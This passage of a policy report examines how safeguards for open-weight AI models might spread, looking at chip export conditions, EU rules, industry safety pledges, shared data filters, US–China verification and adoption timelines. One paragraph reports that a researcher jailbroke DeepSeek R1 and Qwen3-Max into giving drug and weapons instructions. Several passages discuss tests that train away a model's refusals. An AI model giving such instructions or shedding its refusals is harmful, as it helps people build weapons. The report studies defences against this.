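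Developers' own paid services also make them vulnerable to customer pressure. Moonshot's revenue from its paid service has reportedly tripled since it released K3, according to Sharma, and Alibaba has its cloud business to protect. Customers could leave either company over a safety failure, or over a government's warning about one. But Stanford HAI considers it uncertain whether Chinese open-weight developers' business strategies are viable in the long term. A struggling developer may be more willing to accept a large customer's conditions, but it also has less money for expensive tests and is less able to delay a release.

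### Chips and computing power

A developer needs computing power before it starts training, which is also when it must decide whether to filter its data. A condition on access to computing power could therefore influence that decision, whereas a condition on publication would come too late. For example, a cloud company could require a developer renting a large cluster to let an auditor inspect its training data and to test a tampered version of the model before publishing the weights.

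Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud companies help regulators by identifying customers who train the most advanced models, keeping records and enforcing rules. A cloud company can fairly easily measure how much computing a customer uses, but it normally can't see what data the customer is training on. Auditing that data would require the developer's cooperation, and the developer would have to trust the auditor with its trade secrets.

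The American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 instead requires a supplier to get a US licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, because they couldn't legally import them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together and also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later.

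Exporters must check who the data centre's customers are. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), they are expected to keep records of the centre's checks on its customers' ownership and to treat missing information as a warning sign. Exporters could use the same process to collect evidence about safeguards, but the rule doesn't require it.

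The rule leaves room for such a condition because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security will review licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). In January 2026 the bureau began considering some direct sales of chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, on conditions described in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters had to certify that the United States had enough chips, have a third party in the United States test the hardware, and check their customers. The bureau could add a test of the customer's AI models to conditions like these.

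Nvidia also set its own condition earlier in November, telling data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A dominant supplier can evidently set conditions on whom its customers serve without a law requiring it. But Nvidia makes money by selling chips, and it has campaigned against restrictions on open models, so it has little reason to turn away developers over safety.

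### How much Chinese developers depend on foreign chips

Moonshot depends heavily on overseas computing providers. It rents computing power to train its models and prefers to rent it abroad, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The source said that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely, and that the computing power available in China couldn't make up for the loss. Moonshot has reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and begun looking for capacity in Europe.

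The new chip rule could further delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which was already late, partly because American companies had become better at stopping Chinese developers from training on their models' outputs. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If V5 succeeds, DeepSeek will have much less reason than Moonshot to accept an American condition.

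US limits on overseas computing would mainly affect the huge pretraining runs behind new flagship models, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro gained their hacking ability in post-training, starting from models their developers already had. Making access to large training clusters conditional on safeguards might therefore get a developer to filter biology from its next base model's training data, but do less to limit the current model's hacking ability.

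Chinese companies have ways around the rule, though these carry risks. They are exploring access to American and European data centres through local entities with no obvious ties to China, and some clusters in China contain smuggled Nvidia chips. The rule may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill that would extend its authority.

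Chip restrictions also undermine themselves over time. The economist Haishi Li said that American controls hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers (Pak, 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia but that domestic supply could start to improve in 2027. A safety condition would be most useful before then. It would also give developers less reason to switch to Chinese chips than an outright refusal does, because they could keep their Nvidia chips by complying.

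### The containment objection

Chinese officials would probably see an American safety condition as another attempt to hold China back. They could point to the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), in which the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, calls China "our foremost enemy" and says the chip rule will help protect America's lead in AI. The Just Security article that recommends testing Chinese models also recommends action to "degrade China's AI developers". China's foreign ministry has called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI*.

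A condition on chip sales works only if the developer believes that complying will get it the chips. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes from American policies that the implicit answer is as far as possible. If Moonshot's managers think the same, they will expect Washington to find another reason to refuse them chips after they have paid for the safeguard. Beijing might also forbid them to show their training data to a foreign auditor.

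A Chinese developer slowed by chip controls learns nothing about safeguards from the delay, and may later publish the same model with no more protection. Supporters of the controls can still argue that the delay gives defenders more time to prepare.

The United States could make a condition more credible by applying it to American developers too, publishing the test in advance and promising a licence to anyone who passes. It would also help if the condition came from outside the United States. If Moonshot rents computing in Europe, the data centre could require it to follow the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which is already open to developers from every country. But above the chip threshold, the data centre would still need an American licence to serve Moonshot.

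### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls it the "Brussels effect" when companies apply the EU's rules worldwide. In 2023, for instance, Apple put USB-C charging ports on its new iPhones everywhere, ahead of an EU requirement, instead of making a separate phone for Europe. Bradford argues that this happens when the European market is too valuable to leave and making one product for everyone is cheaper than making two.

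Pretraining data filtering meets the second condition well. A developer that wanted a filtered model for Europe and an unfiltered one for everyone else would normally have to pretrain twice, roughly doubling its largest training cost, so it would probably publish the filtered version everywhere. Roland and colleagues' method of training removable modules could change this by letting a developer produce both versions from a single run.

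Changes to post-training are much cheaper to confine to one market. Moonshot trained a second version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without its hacking filter just to measure the filter's effect. It could publish one version for Europe and another elsewhere, though Europeans could still download the other one.

Free distribution makes the first condition much weaker. A phone maker that leaves Europe loses its European sales, but an open-weight developer whose licence excludes Europeans loses no sales of the weights. It can still lose income from hosted services and from agreements with cloud companies.

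The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for developers that earn money in Europe. Alibaba Cloud has data centres in Frankfurt and London, and Alibaba would risk that business if it ignored European rules on Qwen. But DeepSeek could close its service to Europeans and keep publishing weights under the MIT licence, and European companies could still run its next model on their own servers.

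## Can developers or governments agree on a common safeguard?

Developers and governments have agreed on general principles, but none of their main agreements commits open-weight developers to a particular safeguard, such as filtering dangerous biology out of training data. Companies have promised to assess severe risks, but several have since missed their deadline or weakened their promises. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Developers can spread a safeguard without an agreement by publishing tools that make it easy to use.

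### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to assess a model's risks before releasing it and to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable. It would not release a model whose risks it couldn't keep below that level. Each company also promised to publish a framework explaining how it would do this by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

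By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR didn't count, and the other six had published no framework.

Eight of the twelve main publishers of open-weight models signed. Of those, Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI published frameworks, while MiniMax, Mistral and Z.ai did not. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot never signed, and Thinking Machines launched after the deadline. Z.ai has since worked with Concordia AI on a risk framework for open-weight models, but it is mostly advice to developers in general and doesn't commit Z.ai to anything.

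The commitments fit open-weight models badly. They cover only "frontier AI", defined as models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, so a developer whose model is six months behind could argue that the commitments don't apply to it. The promise to secure model weights applies only to weights the company hasn't released. However, companies also agreed to consider foreseeable misuse and how well their safeguards work, which for an open-weight model should include considering tampering.

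Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee much either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave the 12 published frameworks low scores on 65 criteria. Many promises were too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do, or tell later whether it had kept its word. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies have outside reviewers check whether they follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to do so.

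The Seoul text also lets companies change their promises if they publicly explain why, and it sets no penalties. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at certain danger thresholds. Mistral, which the reviewers gave a failing grade, told Axios that their approach penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need.

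### China's industry pledge

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed similar commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed body. The signatories included Baidu, ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of which were major open-weight developers that had not signed the Seoul commitments. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), the companies promised to assess a model's safety before making it public, keep testing it throughout its life, and repair weaknesses promptly. They also promised to define "realistic" baselines for safety risk, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

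DeepSeek can keep the promise to test a model before release, but once people have downloaded the weights, it can't fully keep the one to repair weaknesses.

A July 2025 update called for companies to examine more closely how people might abuse advanced AI. Five companies that hadn't signed the original signed the update. Another 13 companies signed separate commitments on AI agents in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

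It is harder to say how many Chinese companies kept their pledge, partly because it was less specific about what they had to publish. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but didn't release the results. A reader claimed in a comment on AI Frontiers that DeepSeek and other major companies disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the pledge. Even if that is right, the disclosures were the companies' own accounts.

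In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, released test results for 15 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, focusing on how safely they write code. It rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT kept most of the results anonymous, which spares developers embarrassment and means customers can't tell which models to avoid. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its list of test topics, though the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that list.

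### Publishing tools that others can use

A developer that has never signed a pledge may still use a safeguard if someone else has already built most of it. Stephen Casper told a Washington seminar in February 2026 that the main bottlenecks for open models include managing and governing risk as well as unsolved technical problems, according to *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026). Shared tools could help with both.

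Collecting trillions of words of training text is a lot of work, so small developers often start from datasets that others have published. If the most convenient dataset has already had dangerous biology removed, a developer gets a filtered model by default and has to work to put the material back. This works even if the developer is in a country with no AI law or has never heard of data filtering. Publishing a free tool is also much less likely to draw complaints under competition law than an agreement between rivals to delay their releases.

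Removing harmful material from a public training dataset benefits every developer who trains on the new version. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B, a public list of billions of web images used to train Stable Diffusion, included links to child sexual abuse material. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the list, withdrew it and in August 2024 released a version with 2,236 suspect links removed. The release did not change models already trained on the old list or remove copies of the list that people had kept.

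Tests also spread across borders without a treaty. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework for advanced models. Zhang and colleagues report that the framework recommends measuring biological risk with WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two tests created largely by American researchers.

The largest developers are less likely to use a ready-made dataset, because companies like Alibaba and Moonshot prepare their own. They would need a filter they could run on their own text, with instructions for fitting it into a training run. They would also want evidence that filtering doesn't hurt the performance of models as large as theirs, since the published experiments used far smaller ones. A company with spare computing power could test this by training two much larger models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and publishing the comparison.

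### Problems with a shared filter

A filter built for English may let the same facts through in Chinese or Russian, and language models can often use knowledge they learned in one language to answer questions in another. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, a filter that missed half the relevant labels achieved very little, which suggests that such gaps could matter a lot. Chinese developers train on a lot of Chinese text, so they would need word lists and example documents prepared by Chinese-speaking biologists. In a joint project, each country could build the part of the filter that covers its own language.

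Developers may also distrust a foreign filter. A Chinese company could suspect that an American filter removes useful science to hold Chinese models back, and an American company could suspect that a Chinese filter removes politically sensitive text. Publishing the code helps, since anyone can then read the filter's list of key terms. But in a filter like the one from O'Brien and colleagues, the second stage is a small AI model, and reading its code won't reveal what it has learned to remove. A cautious developer would have to run the model and check a sample of the documents it discards.

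A more serious problem is that someone could use a good filter to find the material it is meant to remove, by running it over public web pages and keeping what it flags. Publishing only the cleaned dataset doesn't solve this if the original is public, because comparing the two shows which documents were removed.

A crude filter reveals less to an attacker about which documents are dangerous. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged many harmless documents, so someone searching the flagged documents for dangerous material would still have a lot of sorting to do. A precise filter removes less useful text, but the documents it flags are a better guide for an attacker.

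LAION avoided part of this problem by checking its list against digital fingerprints that identify known abuse images without revealing them. Fingerprints work less well for dangerous knowledge, because two papers can describe the same laboratory method in different words. The filter's makers could share its most sensitive parts only with developers they trust, but then those parts wouldn't reach the unknown developers who are the main reason for publishing the filter.

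### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing had presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States had issued no matching statement.

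The U.S. and China went a little further when Xi visited Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which say the dialogue is for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits. The governments scheduled the next exchange for November and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Open-weight models make such reporting harder. If a criminal in a third country attacks a hospital with a modified Chinese model,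 the developer in Beijing probably won't know. If the hospital's government could identify the model, it could use the channel to tell China, but China would have no duty to act.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also said both leaders want AI regulations, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. None of these announcements covers what a developer should do before publishing a model's weights.

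### International bodies and joint testing

China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) places all 29 founding members, including Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Russia, in the Global South. At the launch, Xi promised to help developing countries build AI skills. WAICO could use such training to distribute filters and tests to new developers that have little contact with Western institutions.

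WAICO may have other priorities, though. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees it as a way to compete with the United States over AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. Schaefer says China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies have not been very successful, but thinks this offer is more attractive than most.

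The AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and several other governments belong to an international network. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the network is meant to speed up safety research and build a common understanding of best practice. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. The exercise mostly covered general knowledge, accuracy and languages, so it served more as practice in joint testing than as a check for dangerous abilities. AISI and CAISI's 2026 study of Kimi K3 was closer to what a safety agreement would need.

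China is not in the network, but some Chinese officials and researchers want tests that count in more than one country. In March 2026 Zhou Bowen, who heads both Shanghai AI Laboratory and a new AI safety group at the standards committee TC260, called for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. A company like Moonshot would much rather pass one test than separate ones for Beijing, Brussels and Washington. It would also have a reason to take the shared test seriously, since failing would shut it out of several markets at once.

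The United States is unlikely to support such a system if the United Nations runs it. When the UN appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the United States called the panel "a significant overreach" and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

### Can each side check what the other does?

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open-weight models are unusually well suited to an agreement between countries that don't trust each other. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it themselves. To check a promise about a closed model, American or Chinese officials would need cooperation from the other country's developer.

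Loke and Casper also think the two countries' interests overlap more than people assume. Both governments see open models as good for their economies and have started testing them for misuse. A serious incident could turn the public in either country against open release. Anyone can use a published model, so its benefits aren't limited to the country that made it. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a working group of technical experts, which could later write a shared standard for high-risk open-weight models.

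The argument about verification is strong for promises about what a model can do, but much weaker for promises about how its developer made it.

| What an agreement might require | How the other country could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores below a set level on dangerous biology, even with its refusals trained away | Repeat the training and the test on the published weights | Abilities that a better attack would bring out |
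| The developer removed certain material before pretraining | Inspect the training data and records | Data the developer didn't show the inspectors |
| The developer waits 30 days between opening a hosted service and publishing the weights | Compare the dates | Whether any safety work took place |
| Outside testers get access before release | Ask the testers | Whether the developer acted on what they found |
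| The model carries a provenance mark | Run the detector | Derivative models that have lost the mark |

An agreement would therefore be easier to check if it limited the finished model's abilities and left the method to the developer. A government worried about pathogens doesn't much care why a model does badly on virology questions, but it does need to know how easily someone could teach the model what is missing. Testers would therefore also have to measure how much extra training that takes.

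Both countries would have to agree on the test without making the questions public, since a developer could train its model to fail them and the questions might help a weapons maker. Each country could keep its own questions private and publish only the scores. They could first run both sets of questions on the same older open-weight models to see whether the two tests rank the models in roughly the same order.

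Testing weights after they are published is too late to prevent a first violation, so testers would need access earlier. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability before Moonshot published the weights, but a hosted service doesn't usually let outsiders train away a model's refusals. To test that, they would need the developer to give them the weights in advance or run the training for them. Either way, the two sides would need some of the trust that Loke and Casper hoped to do without.

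Checking training data takes even more trust. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training. An inspector who later saw the data could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed it, but could not confirm that the developer had trained on that data and nothing else. The inspector would also see valuable trade secrets, so both sides might prefer an inspector from a third country.

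MacCarthy, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, points out that rival governments have solved similar problems in arms control, where they worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspections and exchanges of missile data. MacCarthy thinks the United States and China could at least share methods for testing whether AI models help people make biological or chemical weapons. This would be a much smaller step than allowing inspections, and neither country would have to reveal how it trains its models.

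### Reasons to doubt an agreement

Trump was blunt about the limits of cooperation at the end of the September summit. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said of America's lead in AI, "I'm not looking to open it up," and added that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In November, the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, his administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

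Some American experts don't think Beijing would keep its side of a bargain. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before one of the 2026 summits, former National Security Council official McGuire predicted that China would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. McGuire recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Chinese officials might also doubt the good faith of an American government that discusses safety while cutting off their country's supply of chips.

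Loke and Casper warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards to gain an advantage over the other. The United States could choose a test that it expects Chinese models to fail, then use the results to justify a ban it already wanted. China could use a certificate from a friendly tester to sell its models abroad. An official commentary on one of China's safety frameworks said the framework would help to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand globally, as the China Media Project reported in late 2025. That motive isn't necessarily bad, since the prospect of foreign customers could lead a developer to filter its data, but a government that mainly wants the certificate will prefer an easy test.

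The China Media Project also tested two models from companies that had signed the Chinese industry pledge, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Its researcher got them to give instructions for making drugs and weapons, using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. This doesn't prove that either company broke its promise to test its models. The pledge sets no passing score, so a company can run every test it promised and still publish a model that does badly on them.

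Chinese leaders seem to be taking AI safety more seriously. In a July 2026 speech, Xi warned about losing control of AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's collection that Beijing treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but that this has begun to change as they approach the frontier. Lu is unsure whether words will lead to action. Xi also reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI in the same speech, so Beijing is more likely to accept a standard that lets developers keep publishing weights.

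In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes a more modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own models safer for its own reasons, so neither would have to rely much on the other's promises. This works best for safeguards that a country would want even if its rival did nothing.

Biology is probably the most promising area for a common safeguard. A pandemic could reach both countries whichever model helped start it, and neither gains much from letting amateurs download models that help with pathogens. A test that both countries can run on published weights would also make each less worried that a foreign developer that refuses the safeguard will undo its own developers' work.

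Hacking is different because both governments want the ability to hack for their own intelligence services and for defending their networks. Each might prefer that only the other side's developers give it up, and even a perfect test wouldn't change that.

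## How fast could a new safeguard spread?

Safeguards that are hard to remove have spread slowly. One of them, the adversarial fine-tuning test, took 11 months to reach a second open-weight developer, and none is general practice yet. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 4 to 7 months at hacking, so at this pace a safeguard invented in response to a new danger would arrive after the first open-weight models that pose that danger.

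### The stages of adoption

A safeguard usually starts as a research result. Someone then has to show that it works in a full-size model, and one developer has to use it in a release before rivals copy it and it becomes routine. Even then, people keep using older models that lack it. The table shows how far two safeguards had got by December 2026.

| Stage | Filtering biology from pretraining data | Adversarial fine-tuning test |
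|---|---|---|
| Research result | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Proof at full scale | No published comparison near the size of today's largest models | August 2025, on gpt-oss |
| First open-weight adopter | gpt-oss, August 2025, with a partial filter | gpt-oss, August 2025 |
| First rival to follow | No clear case | Inkling, July 2026 |
| General practice | Not reached | Not reached |
| Replacement of older models | Barely begun | Not needed, since the test adds nothing to the weights |

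Data filtering took about 15 months to pass from a closed model to an open-weight one within a single company. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with filters for weapons-related material that it had built for GPT-4o, a closed model released in May 2024. OpenAI was therefore already filtering an open-weight model's data when the paper *Deep Ignorance* came out in August 2025, so the 14 months from that paper to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 don't measure the time to first adoption.

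The figure also combines two different safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology material from pretraining data, while Moonshot filtered hacking material from data used later in training. No large open-weight developer appears to have filtered as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues did. If so, 16 months have passed without a real adopter.

One missing step, a full-scale comparison of models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, need not take long. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, took 2.1 million hours of chip time. Two thousand chips could do that in about six weeks. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, training a second copy on unfiltered data would cost about $4 million. A comparison at the size of Kimi K3 would cost far more, but gpt-oss-120b is already 17 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The delay at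 this stage seems to come mostly from nobody having a reason to pay for the comparison.

The adversarial fine-tuning test had a faster start because OpenAI, which developed it, also had a model to release. Wallace and colleagues published the method with the results for gpt-oss and offered it as guidance for later releases. But OpenAI had told the US government in March 2024 that tests of open weights should cover the ways a malicious user could modify them, so even the test's developer took about 16 months to put the idea into practice. Thinking Machines followed 11 months later.

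### Counting the developers that did not adopt

A timeline that includes only adopters makes any safeguard seem to spread quickly, because it leaves out developers who have not yet adopted it. Casper and colleagues provide a better baseline. In October 2025, two months after gpt-oss came out, they took the ten most-downloaded organisations on Hugging Face that had released a language model that year, chose each one's most popular model family, and read the technical reports to see which safeguards the developers mentioned.

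Six of the ten reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Alibaba's and Google's covered it in one to three sentences, OpenAI's, Nvidia's and Microsoft's in a paragraph, and IBM's in a section. Some of these passages described the later stages of training, not pretraining. Only OpenAI reported testing a tampered model. None of the ten reports mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or provenance marks.

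Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may use a safeguard without reporting it. Readers could also credit a developer with a safeguard it did not use, since a sentence about data curation could describe almost anything.

By December 2026, at least two of the twelve main publishers of open-weight models, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, had reported an adversarial fine-tuning test. Meta might be a third. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta evaluated that small model against its safety framework for open-weight releases before publishing it in August. It's unclear whether the evaluation included training away the model's refusals, or whether Meta ran such a test on the much larger model it released in October, which has 816 billion parameters according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

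Z.ai has endorsed the test but, judging by its publications, has not used it. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI describes worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step for open-weight release, and data filtering as one of the most durable defences available. Tse and colleagues also recommend repeating the affected tests whenever a developer makes a material change to its data, post-training or tools. Z.ai's next flagship release will show whether it has adopted its own recommendations by then.

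### How other measures spread

HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, is the best-documented comparison. Netscape introduced the underlying technology in the mid-1990s. Twenty years later, at the end of 2015, Firefox users loaded fewer than 40% of pages over HTTPS. By February 2020 the figure was 81%.

For most of that time, a website owner had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it, mainly for the benefit of visitors who rarely noticed the difference. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated their installation and renewal. Google had already begun to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results, and in July 2018 its Chrome browser started labelling unencrypted sites "Not secure". Site owners then had a cheap way to comply and a visible penalty if they didn't.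 Open-weight developers have no similarly cheap way to filter their data and face no such penalty if they don't filter it.

The safetensors file format spread faster. Most model files used to be in a Python format called pickle, which can run hidden code on the computer that opens the file. Hugging Face released safetensors as a safer alternative in September 2022. After an outside security audit in 2023, Hugging Face made the format the default in its main software library that November, 14 months after its release. Developers who used the library then adopted the safeguard automatically. The new format also loaded faster, so they gave up nothing. By October 2026 safetensors had moved to a shared home and was listed among the projects on the site that hosts PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

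Even so, Kellas and colleagues reported in their 2025 paper *PickleBall* that about 45% of the popular Hugging Face models they examined still used pickle, although Hugging Face had built a bot that offered to convert existing models. Conversion is possible because it leaves the weights unchanged, but nobody can convert an unfiltered model into a filtered one.

Model cards show that a reporting format can spread much faster than thorough reporting. Researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the cards in a 2019 paper. By January 2026 nearly all of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had one, but Chae and colleagues found many of the safety sections thin. A platform can get developers to fill in a page within a few years. Getting them to run a test and report a bad result is harder, and nobody has yet tried to require it.

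Large companies and governments backed watermarks for AI-generated images. In July 2023, seven leading American AI companies promised the White House to develop ways to mark generated content, and Google launched its SynthID watermark the next month. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch and colleagues checked 50 widely used image generators and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking. Watermarks help the public more than the paying user, and many of the generators were built on open models from other developers. The original Stable Diffusion code added an invisible watermark by default, but anyone running it could delete the line that did so.

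Of these four, HTTPS is the most encouraging precedent for a safeguard with a real cost, because its use doubled in about four years after two decades of slow growth. But browser makers could warn users as they visited a site without HTTPS. Hugging Face could put a similar warning on models without a published tampering test.

### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its duties on general-purpose models five years and three months later, in August 2026. Lawmakers had added those duties to the original proposal during negotiations, as interest in chatbots surged.

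| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts a position that includes duties for foundation models |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models begin |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
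| August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

Even counting from Parliament's position in June 2023, the model rules took more than three years to become enforceable. An open-weight developer releasing a new model every six months would have released about six in that time.

Other governments have moved faster. China published draft rules for public generative AI services in April 2023 and put the final version into force that August. California's SB 53 took effect about a year after its introduction in January 2025, although a broader bill by the same senator had failed the year before. Chinese ministries could issue their rules without a parliamentary vote, and the Californian law mainly requires developers to produce documents.

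The EU could add a new safeguard without passing another law, by revising the Code of Practice that accompanies its AI Act. Experts drafted the code in about ten months, from September 2024 to July 2025, and if the Commission wanted to add a specific tampering test, a revision might take about as long. It would be faster than a new law but weaker, because the code is voluntary.

### What incidents have changed

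A visible failure can push a company to offer a safeguard quickly, but making it the default can take much longer. In October 2010 a programmer released Firesheep, a browser add-on that let anyone on a public Wi-Fi network take over other users' accounts on sites including Facebook. Three months later Facebook let users turn on HTTPS for the whole site, but it didn't make this the default for everyone until July 2013.

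Response times to AI incidents show a similar range. X announced restrictions on Grok within weeks of the surge in sexualised images. LAION took eight months to publish a cleaned version of its image list after researchers found links to child abuse material in it. The EU's ban on nudification tools began to apply eleven months after the Grok episode began. That was fast for European law, because legislators could attach the ban to an amendment they were already considering.

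An incident can prompt a developer to act only if somebody connects it to a model. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that the company could discover this partly because it runs a closed system. Hacking can leave evidence even when the model is open. In August 2026, according to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

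Public alarm might not help safeguards spread either. After a disaster, governments might try to ban open weights, and developers might then spend their effort on fighting the ban. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News, the letter accepted that the models carry "real and distinct risks", so its signatories might support a safeguard if they saw it as the alternative to a ban.

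### A simple model of adoption

Suppose ten developers each make a major release every six months, starting six months after a safeguard becomes available. At each release, a developer that hasn't adopted the safeguard does so with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never drops it. After *n* releases each, the expected share of developers that have adopted it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that all ten have adopted it is that share raised to the tenth power.

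The uptake of OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning test gives a rough estimate of *p*. In the 16 months after OpenAI published the test, the other eleven main publishers had about 25 chances to copy it, counting one chance per publisher every six months and allowing for two that entered the market late. One is known to have done so, which suggests a *p* of about 4%. If two more ran the test without reporting it, *p* is about 12%.

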